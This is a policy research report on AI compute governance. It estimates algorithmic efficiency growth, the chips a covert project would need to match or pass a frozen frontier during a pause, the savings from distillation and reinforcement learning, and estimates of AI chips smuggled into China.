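In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations behind the earlier estimate, which implied a total efficiency gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, they reduced it by 7.9× compared with an older design, less than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Even with generous estimates from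 other studies for better data and other changes they had not tested, the total stayed below 100×.

They found most of the missing gain by varying the scale. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, replaced the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. It needed 7.9× less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, but 29× less to reach a higher one. The gap grows to 352× when extrapolated to the amount of compute used in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP on the trend they used. A second change, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text, also saves more at larger scale. The reconstructed total gain is 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year, and these two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

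The extrapolation is the weak point because the largest models tested had under 30 million weights. In his Epoch AI review, Ho called it heroic to extend such results across five orders of magnitude of compute. The general pattern is more credible than the exact multipliers.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested data as well as model design. They took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed by 12× and better model design by 3.7×. Together they reduced it by about 15×, or 1.57× a year.

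This is the lowest of the estimates, and Patel and Han gave reasons to expect this. Their runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale. They left out synthetic data, improvements in how models split text into units, and reinforcement learning, which they consider the source of much of the progress since 2024. Their result is therefore closer to a floor for past progress than to a central estimate. Data may also matter less in large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text that would crowd out better material in a small one.

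### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it compares | Reduction per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | recipes and data of 2019–2025, retrained at small scale | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | designs of 2012–2023, retrained and extrapolated | 2.1× | depends on scale |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | models of 2012–2023, pre-training only | about 3× | 1.5–64× |
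| Ho and colleagues | benchmark scores and compute of past models | about 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI (Ho's judgement) | all training, including post-training | about 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× |

The ranges cover different kinds of uncertainty. Patel and Han's narrow range covers only the noise in their own experiment, while the ranges for Ho's judgement and for MIRI are 80 percent intervals meant to include everything Ho and MIRI were unsure of.

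The estimates differ partly because the studies count different things. Counting only pre-training gives low figures, and including post-training raises them. The studies also cover different periods. The MIRI data begin in 2023, so they include the arrival of reasoning models.

The larger difference is between catching up and moving the frontier. Scher measured how fast the compute needed for an ability falls after some model has already shown it. Later developers can copy from that first model, but a project trying to build something new has nothing to copy. Ho and colleagues tried to remove such copying from their main estimate by leaving out models they knew had learned from larger ones. In an appendix, they used a method like Scher's and got about 10× a year, with a range from 2× to 400×. A rate of 16× or more may be right for a project trying to match GPT-5, but it should not be applied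 to the 5 × 10^27 target, which stands for a model beyond the frontier.

Several estimates cluster around 3× to 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the eight-month halving time alongside a guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and a figure of about 3× from a study of AI prices. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The price study removed the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, but it measured the cost of running models, which can fall even if the cost of training them doesn't.

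### Would the gains continue in a pause?

All of these rates come from years in which compute was growing quickly. Gundlach and colleagues used a trend in which the compute budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year. If new methods help large runs more than small ones, some of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas is the effect of larger budgets on a few old ones. They conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, might slow algorithmic progress substantially. At 10^16 FLOP, they estimate a total gain of perhaps 20× over about a decade, or only about 1.3× a year.

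They also showed that the rate depends on the starting point. If developers train a series of modern transformers, each with more compute than the last, the efficiency of the series appears to grow by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs. When measured against a plain modern transformer, the series is twice as efficient throughout, with no growth. A covert project already has the methods known on the day the pause begins, so it can't gain again from having replaced LSTMs. Only methods that improve on that day's best practice will reduce the number of chips it needs, and no study in the table measures progress from that baseline.

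Finding such methods may take large experiments too. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes a review and tests by his group at the University of Chicago. Three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed for a small model by about 3.5×. The transformer and related methods, whose benefits appear only at scale, saved 10× to 50× or more, and he attributes perhaps 99 percent of the historical gain to changes of that kind. One example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. It seemed to offer little when it appeared in 2019, because researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare. Conversely, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

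Other evidence suggests that progress depends less on scale. DeepSeek trained V3 under American export controls and got strong results with far fewer chip-hours than Llama 3.1 405B used, although Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at scale. Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could speed up its own development, replied to Josephson's group that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though only a few organisations could afford frontier runs. Ho adds that models improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

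Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would raise ability by about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, compared with 0.55 a year at the frontier, where compute was also growing. On that estimate, freezing compute would remove a little less than half of the progress. The range for the 0.3 figure is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 units, and the calculation assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

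The argument about scale seems stronger against a small laboratory than against a project with hundreds of thousands of hidden chips. One H100 at 35 percent utilisation does 10^19 FLOP, the largest budget Patel and Han used, in about eight hours. A hundred do about 9 × 10^22 FLOP in a month, several times the budget Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to. Josephson accepted in his reply to Davidson that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are probably enough to identify the promising ideas. A covert project of the size considered here could run many such experiments at once. Lawful researchers could too, if the rules allowed it, since a 90 percent cut leaves about 2 million H100e running. If they published their results, the covert project would get them without using any of its own chips.

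AI assistants might make up for a shortage of researchers. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt told Patel and Han that many past improvements in training data are of a kind that an automated researcher could find by training on different texts and comparing the results. Whether progress would then accelerate depends on the returns to research, which equal 1 if doubling all the research effort to date doubles efficiency. Above 1, AI systems that improve their own software would make progress accelerate. Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1. Ho thinks they understate the returns by assuming too low a rate of past progress, but also overstate them by crediting researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. He leans against expecting explosive progress of this kind, but gives something like a 15 percent chance that automated research would produce a hundred-thousand-fold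 gain in one year.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that AI systems might need millions of recorded examples of every job before they could learn to do it. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. A covert project would also be limited by its supply of chips, because any chip running its automated researchers is unavailable for experiments or training.

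For a target beyond the frontier, a range of 1.5× to 3× a year for algorithmic progress seems reasonable. The upper figure assumes research carries on much as before and its results spread. Rahman used the lower figure for a strict treaty, after corresponding with its drafters. They aim to stop algorithmic progress altogether, but Rahman thought a partial reduction more realistic. The lower figure is an assumption with no measurement behind it, and it should not be used for a pause that leaves research alone. If AI assistants turned out to be very productive, even 3× would be too low.

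### When to start the run

Faster algorithmic progress gives a covert project a reason to wait, because a training run that begins next year needs less compute than one that begins today. But a pause lasts for a limited time, and waiting uses up some of it.

Suppose that the project has a fixed stock of chips that can do *R* FLOP a year, and that its target would take *C* FLOP with the methods available at the start of the pause. If efficiency grows by a factor *a* each year and the project waits *s* years before it starts, the run lasts (*C* ÷ *R*) × *a*^(−*s*) years. The model is ready at:

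finish time = *s* + (*C* ÷ *R*) × *a*^(−*s*)

Each extra day of waiting shortens the run by ln(*a*) days for every year the run would last, so waiting saves time overall only while the run would take more than 1/ln(*a*) years. The fastest plan is to wait until the run would take that long, which is 0.9 years at 3× and 2.5 years at 1.5×, or to start at once if it would already take less.

Rahman uses a fuller version, which he credits to Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI (2022). It adds the growth rates of hardware efficiency and spending to that of software, because a developer who waits can also buy better chips with a larger budget. At the growth rates outside a pause, the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months. Under a strict treaty, with hardware improving by 6 percent a year, software by 50 percent and spending by 3 percent, it is 740 days. For a project that can't add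 to its hidden stock of chips, only the software growth rate applies.

The same rule also gives the smallest stock of chips that can finish a run by a deadline. To reach the 5 × 10^27 FLOP target within two years, a project needs about 229,000 H100e if methods don't improve. If methods improve 3× a year, it waits 13 months, until the run needs only 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and then finishes in the remaining 11 months with about 152,000 H100e.

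| Efficiency growth per year | Longest run worth starting | H100e to finish within one year | H100e to finish within two years | Start of the two-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no limit | 458,000 | 229,000 | at once |
| 1.5× | 2.5 years | 458,000 | 229,000 | at once |
| 2.1× | 1.3 years | 458,000 | 209,000 | after 8 months |
| 3× | 0.9 years | 456,000 | 152,000 | after 13 months |
| 6× | 0.56 years | 372,000 | 62,000 | after 17 months |
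| 10× | 0.43 years | 287,000 | 29,000 | after 19 months |

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it barely reduces the number of chips needed for a single training run in a one-year pause, because there is too little time to wait for better algorithms and then train. In a two-year pause, it reduces the number by a third. Each additional year then divides the number by three, so a limit on hidden chips that is safe for a two-year pause would be three times too high for a three-year pause. If efficiency grows by only 1.5× a year, it doesn't reduce the chips needed for a single run in a one-year or two-year pause.

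Waiting is also risky. If the project with 152,000 chips waits 13 months expecting 3× algorithmic progress and gets 1.5×, its run takes almost two years instead of eleven months and ends about a year after the pause does. A project that starts early has time to repeat a failed run and can still apply some later discoveries, particularly in post-training. The formula leaves out these discoveries because it treats the methods as fixed from the first day of the run.

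A whole project involves much of the wait for better algorithms anyway, because its experiments come before the final run. In a two-year project, the final run takes up only the last ten weeks to six months, so it can use at least a year and a half of algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for experiments falls in proportion to that for the final run, progress of 3× a year reduces the hardware needed to reach the 5 × 10^27 target in two years from 0.9–2.3 million H100e to about 180,000–320,000. Progress of 1.5× a year reduces it only to 0.5–1.1 million.

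A hidden stock of 600,000 H100e would therefore be enough for a two-year project at 3×. At 1.5×, it would be enough only if the project needed few experiments beyond the minimum, which is unlikely for a model beyond the frontier. In a one-year pause, it would fall short even at 3×, because the project would need about 800,000 to 1.7 million H100e.

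## Is catching up with a frozen frontier easier than passing it?

Matching an existing model takes less compute than building the first one, because someone else has already done most of the work of finding methods that succeed. A follower knows that the result is possible and roughly how the leader achieved it. It can read published methods, download open-weight models (those whose developers release the weights) and train on the answers of stronger models. These savings shrink once the follower reaches the frontier and has no stronger model to copy. A hidden stock of chips may therefore be large enough to catch up with the frozen frontier but too small to pass it.

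Just knowing that something works can save time and compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a rival within seven months, with perhaps half the compute. The rival scored about 80 percent on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Several laboratories likewise produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1.

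The compute a covert project needs also depends on which model weights it already has. A project with none must pre-train its own model, while one that downloads open weights needs compute only for further training. A government or laboratory that already holds a frontier model's weights is level with the frontier when the pause begins, so it needs compute only to pass it.

### How far behind the followers are

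Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measures this lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months.

Other measures show longer lags. *How far behind are open models* covers 17 benchmarks and records how long open models took to match each score after a closed model first reached it. The lag is four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers of open models have probably tuned them to the public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure seems a better guide to real ability. It may be somewhat too high, because testers often ran open models through outside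 hosting services that can degrade them slightly, and some closed-model developers had access to parts of the private tests. For cyber abilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026.

A lag in months gives the age of the model that a follower has matched, but the frontier may be well above that model. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. Both scored about 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Still, open models have become much more useful. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks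 that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

The followers have also used far less compute. Epoch AI lists estimates of training compute next to index scores:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for one year | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 46,000 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 6,000 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 385 | 146.5 |
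| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 530 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. Better algorithms would explain a factor of 1.7 of the difference in compute if efficiency grew 3× a year in that time, or a factor of 3 if it grew 10×. That leaves a factor of roughly four to seven unexplained. Distillation and tuning to benchmarks could account for it, and so could an error in the estimate of GPT-5's compute, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

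Followers' more recent models are still small by frontier standards. By a common rule, pre-training compute is six times the number of active parameters (the weights a model uses for each token, or piece of text) times the number of tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's own report, gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models. Training it therefore took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 890 H100s for a year, before post-training. DeepSeek estimates that the model trails the frontier by three to six months. But followers' models are growing. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion total parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's model. Matching the frontier of late 2026 will probably take more compute than matching GPT-5 did.

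### What DeepSeek's low figure leaves out

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a follower with little compute. In its V3 report, it priced the 2.8 million chip-hours used to train the model at $2 each, or about $5.6 million. DeepSeek then built the reasoning model R1 on V3 with little additional compute and released it in January 2025. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental version, took 100,000 chip-hours ($200,000 at the same price), or 3.75 percent of the pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates R1's total at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that o1, which R1 matched on some benchmarks, took ten times as much.

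The $5.6 million is what it would cost to rent the chips for one successful run. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek acknowledged, and also salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Epoch AI thinks many claims about R1's cheapness are overstated. If DeepSeek divided its spending in the same proportions as the three developers in Denain and Wu's comparison, the whole effort cost four to ten times as much as the run, or $22–56 million.

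The dispute matters little for a pause, because even the higher multiple implies only about 3,000 H100s for a year, or 0.5% of a hidden stock of 600,000. A few hundred chips would not be enough, despite what the V3 figure might suggest, but a competent group could still reach the level of early 2025 under a chip limit in the tens of thousands.

Another objection is that DeepSeek may have used American companies' compute indirectly, by training on their models' outputs. Analysts compared the words that different models overuse and inferred that DeepSeek had switched from OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI wasn't sure how much weight this evidence deserves.

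### How much distillation saves

In the strict sense, distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible output. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that people now mostly use the term for training a weaker model to predict a stronger model's answers.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but by less than tenfold. The saving depends heavily on the test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, those models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA, which tests hard science questions, and orders of magnitude less on MATH, which tests competition problems. Across a broader range of benchmarks, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training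 text, but distillation was only one part of how it was trained.

Small student models also lose ability. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, while its 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1 percent and its 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8 percent. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. A project that wants only one narrow ability can save much more compute.

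Distillation doesn't take much data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, to distill R1 into smaller models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and said that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic's count of the exchanges deserves more trust than its judgment of their effect, because it could see the traffic but not how much the data improved its rivals' models, and because it argued that the finding supports export controls, which it favors.

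People who train models tend to think the effect is smaller. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a writer at the AI developer Zyphra, argues that distilled data mainly gives a model an initial ability to reason. The large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Even this first step is optional, since DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without it. American companies pay human experts to write out solutions, and Chinese companies could do the same but prefer distillation because it is far cheaper.

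Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, agrees on the main point. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says distillation is most useful when a model enters a new domain, and that it has contributed less to the final result as reinforcement learning has grown. He also notes that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher.

This is hard to settle from outside, as the case of Kimi K3 shows. The White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to develop it, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* (2026), and the model sometimes introduced itself as Claude. Lambert thinks Fable came out too late to have had much influence. Both could be partly right if Moonshot had trained on answers from earlier Claude models.

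Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 suggests that a follower can catch up without distilling another company's model. Microsoft says it trained the model without such distillation and that the model matches Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. Opus 4.6 was about four months old when MAI-Thinking-1 launched in June 2026. LabIndex's *MAI-Thinking-1* gives 35 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, or 580 H100s running for a year. MAI-Thinking-1 may still have learned from other models. The Zyphra writer doubts that anyone can remove every trace of other models' reasoning from web text, and Bouchard's *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?* points out that Microsoft distilled its own models later in training. A result on one programming test is also weak evidence of general ability. But if Microsoft's account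 is roughly right, a well-funded follower can do without distillation, and blocking it would raise the number of chips needed by less than the several-fold saving suggests.

### When the frontier stops moving

All these followers were trying to catch leaders who kept improving. Catching up would be easier in a pause because the frontier would not move. If a covert project could progress as fast as the best open-weight developers, it would match the frozen frontier within four to ten months, before a pause of one or two years ended.

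A clandestine project could probably still learn from existing models. Companies could keep serving users on their permitted chips if the rules allowed it, and anyone can run an open-weight model privately. Developers already learn from open-weight models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines began post-training its model Inkling with outputs from Kimi K2.5. No authority can recall weights that people have already downloaded or answers they have already collected.

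Blocking access to the closed models would have some effect. Anthropic said in October 2026 that new defenses had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99 percent. Later that month, NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* relayed a report by The Information that the two Chinese companies had relied heavily on Astra instead. Nobody has published technical evidence for this, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. If the report is true, the companies switched to another source when one was closed, and only a rule covering every frontier developer would work. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a complete cutoff would be a temporary setback, mostly for independent companies with no large business of their own to supply data.

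Once the project reaches the frontier, it loses these advantages, because it has no stronger model to learn from and no proof that the next step will work. MiniMax's behavior shows how much followers value access to newer models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In a pause, there would be no new model to switch to. The compute the project needs would then fall only at the slower rate for new methods, 1.5× to 3× a year.

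### Can a fixed base model keep improving?

The cheapest way to pass the frontier would be to train a finished model further, without pre-training a larger one. The most detailed public account of such training is *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi. It describes reinforcement learning on a model with 42 billion active parameters, at a cost of $2.6 million. The model's score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during the run. A smaller version's score rose from 48.7 to 65.7 in a run that cost $0.9 million. Scores also rose on office tasks, visual tasks and cybersecurity.

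At rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip, the $2.6 million cost of reinforcement learning would pay for about 100 to 200 H100s for a year. Pre-training the larger model on 30 trillion tokens would take about 690 H100s for a year by the usual formula. Reinforcement learning therefore used 14 to 29 percent as many chip-hours as pre-training, compared with 3.75 percent for R1-Zero and about 1 percent for all post-training before reasoning models. Generating the model's attempts accounted for 44 percent of the cost, updating its weights for another 44 percent, and grading the attempts for the remaining 12 percent. The $2.6 million doesn't include creating the tasks or the further training on text, code, images, video and audio that Xiaomi did before this phase.

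Epoch AI's scores also support this. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 142.2 with an estimated 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Six months later, V3.2 scored 146.5 with 4.2 × 10^24. The score rose by about four points, half the average gap between open and closed models, with 5 percent more compute. However, the margins of error overlap. DeepSeek also had better models to learn from, so a project at the frontier shouldn't expect to improve as fast.

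Reinforcement learning and distillation may also be limited in how far they can take a model. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) summarizes studies in which researchers gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. On that measure, base models did as well as or better than the same models after reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Distillation seems able to teach a model new reasoning, but only reasoning that its teacher model already has.

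I'd-be-safe reasoning from this ceiling would be a mistake for a pause, because reliability is itself dangerous.

A model that breaks into a computer network one time in a hundred is a much smaller threat than one that succeeds almost every time, even if both have the same underlying ability.

A larger base model does help. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that, among models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, the larger ones learned more efficiently, though the advantage leveled off at the top of the range. With the same compute, the 32-billion-parameter model initially outperformed the 72-billion one because it could complete more training steps. A project with few chips might therefore do better to train a medium-sized model for longer.

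### What each starting point costs

These figures allow a rough comparison of the starting points. The second row assumes that a follower can match Astra with a tenth of the compute OpenAI used, about the saving Kimi K2.5 achieved against GPT-5. The last row assumes a further round of reinforcement learning on Astra that is as large, relative to pre-training, as Xiaomi's. A whole project takes four to ten times as much compute as the run itself when catching up, and ten times as much when surpassing.

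| Starting point | Goal | One run (H100e for one year) | Whole project (H100e for one year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | GPT-5's level | 530 | 2,100–5,300 |
| Nothing | Astra's level | 6,000–8,000 | 25,000–83,000 |
| Open weights | A better model on the same base | 100–200 | 400–2,000 |
| Frontier weights | Somewhat beyond Astra | 9,000–24,000 | 90,000–240,000 |

The Astra rows are much less certain than the others. Nobody has shown that a follower can match Astra with a tenth of its compute, and the saving could be smaller because OpenAI has presumably adopted the same efficient methods. OpenAI has also already done reinforcement learning on Astra, so another round of the same size might add less than it did for Xiaomi. If post-training already takes as many chips as pre-training, a worthwhile extra round could need several times the number of chips in the table.

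Even so, a hidden stock of 600,000 H100e would be enough for every row. Limits on hidden chips can't realistically stop a capable group from reaching GPT-5's level, which open-weight models have already passed. Limits that kept the hidden stock below a few tens of thousands of chips could make it hard to match Astra from scratch. Someone who holds frontier weights could make modest progress with far fewer chips than the 1.8 to 4.6 million that a one-year project at 5 × 10^27 FLOP would need, so securing those weights matters as much as finding chips.

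### Experiments, researchers and data

Epoch AI argues that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't overtake them. Copying methods and distilling models only help it catch up. To get ahead, it has to find new methods faster than the leaders, who can run more experiments. The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn more, around $350,000 a year compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

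Some of this argument is weaker in a pause. Epoch AI compares developers who are all advancing, whereas a covert project would be competing with leaders who had stopped or slowed down. If the pause lasted long enough, the project could spend years on an advance that the leaders would have made in months. Epoch AI also discounts copying because leaders learn from their followers too, but a covert project would use other developers' papers without publishing its own.

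A project would still need compute for experiments. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that small tests can mislead in reinforcement learning too, but that the early part of a training run predicts the final result well. A project could therefore reduce the compute its search needs by abandoning bad runs early.

Finding people might be harder than finding compute. A pause would leave many experienced researchers with less to do, and some might be willing to join a state project. But the project couldn't advertise, and each recruit might expose it. A government that already employs such researchers would have a large advantage over a criminal group or a small company.

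New data would be hard to get for similar reasons. Companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by paying experts to solve problems for AI developers, and a covert project that hired experts on that scale would attract attention. It would also have no customers whose use of its models could show where they fail. The Zyphra writer would reply that reinforcement learning generates its own data from the model's attempts. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The developer still needs varied tasks and graders that the model can't trick, which the same writer considers the real bottleneck.

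A new type of algorithm could make all of these estimates wrong. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* sets out a plan for a long slowdown. One commenter objected that researchers who can still share ideas will probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another thought this unlikely, arguing that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Research on algorithmic efficiency better supports the second commenter, but it covers improvements to known kinds of model and can't rule out a different kind.

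## How many AI chips have escaped export controls?

The assumed hidden stock of 600,000 H100e is based on estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China despite US export controls. These controls are the nearest precedent for restricting access to such chips. The most detailed estimate is 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, but the true number could be less than half or more than twice that.

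### What the controls forbid

The United States has changed its rules so often that the same chip could be legal to export one month and illegal the next. According to Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026), the Commerce Department imposed broad controls on advanced computing chips in October 2022. Exporters need a licence for the fastest chips, and the department refuses it by default for buyers in China. It tightened the rules in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply.

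In April 2025 the department also began requiring a licence for the H20. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The United States lifted this restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

The rules loosened further in December 2025, when the US government announced that it would allow exports of some stronger chips, including Nvidia's H200, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but more memory. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that the Commerce Department approved licences for that many chips over the next six months. It is unclear how many reached China. If most were H200s and all arrived, legal imports in those six months probably gave China more compute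 than all the smuggling since the controls began.

### Counting from the cases

Epoch AI estimated how many chips were smuggled using two models. One counts chips diverted from lawful trade, and the other counts smuggled chips sold to buyers in China. The two totals should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

The first model starts with the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that clearly failed. Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips (282,000 H100e), and two cases account for almost 90 percent of the H100e total. Prosecutors allege that people linked to Supermicro, an American server maker, diverted $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 80,000 chips (141,000 H100e). Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips,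 but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 count as 111,000 H100e because most seem to be Blackwells.

Allegations can be wrong, and chips that left lawful trade may never have reached China. The model therefore varies the Supermicro figure from half the alleged amount to all of it, and the Megaspeed figure from zero to 50,000 chips. It also treats the reports as about 80 percent accurate overall. It then divides the result by the detection rate, the share of smuggled compute that has been discovered, which is assumed to have a median of 25 percent.

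A rough calculation using the middle of each range gives about 106,000 H100e for Supermicro, 56,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for all other cases. Eighty percent of that total is about 150,000, and dividing by 25 percent gives 600,000. Epoch AI instead drew random values from the ranges many times and got a median of about 530,000, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

### The detection rate

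Most of that uncertainty comes from the detection rate. The same 150,000 detected H100e imply 1.5 million smuggled if the rate is 10 percent, but only 190,000 if it is 80 percent. Epoch AI gives a range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note, and it concedes that the evidence isn't enough to determine the rate.

Nobody can measure the detection rate directly, because that would require counting the smuggled chips that went unnoticed. Epoch AI based its median estimate on detection rates for other offences, mainly tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It expected a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That seems reasonable for companies that keep business records, but the estimate still relies on analogy.

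Weak enforcement is a reason to suspect a lower rate. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit in just three reported cases, while the responsible US agency had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. Inspections can also fail. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that a Commerce Department officer went to check on servers that were supposed to be in storage but had already gone to China, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

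Known chip smuggling is concentrated in large schemes, which suggests a higher detection rate. Large schemes leave more invoices and customs records than small ones, so investigators may have found a larger share of the smuggled chips than of the smugglers. But one missed scheme as large as the alleged Supermicro one would add over 100,000 H100e to the total.

Cases also take years to surface. US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but released details only in November 2026, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The detection rate for chips smuggled in 2025 should therefore rise over time. Multiplying the chips in each newly revealed case by four and adding them to the old total would overcount, because the old total's estimate of undetected chips probably already includes most of them.

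### Counting from the sellers

The second model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in mid-2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have restricted chips. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

Following CNAS, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For 2025 it widened the range to 20 to 200 sellers because fewer reporters had counted them. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, while the H20 was restricted, because the Financial Times had found one firm that sold almost $400 million in chips during that period. It then added chips that end users import without a dealer, which it estimated at about 18 percent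 of the total.

For 2024, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would be near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, for a total of 120,000 chips, or about 146,000 with direct imports. The model has a long upper tail because a few very large sellers could raise the average. Its median for both years together is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averaged the two models, giving more weight to the first, and got a median of 660,000 H100e, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the interval, smuggling would have supplied more than half of China's compute.

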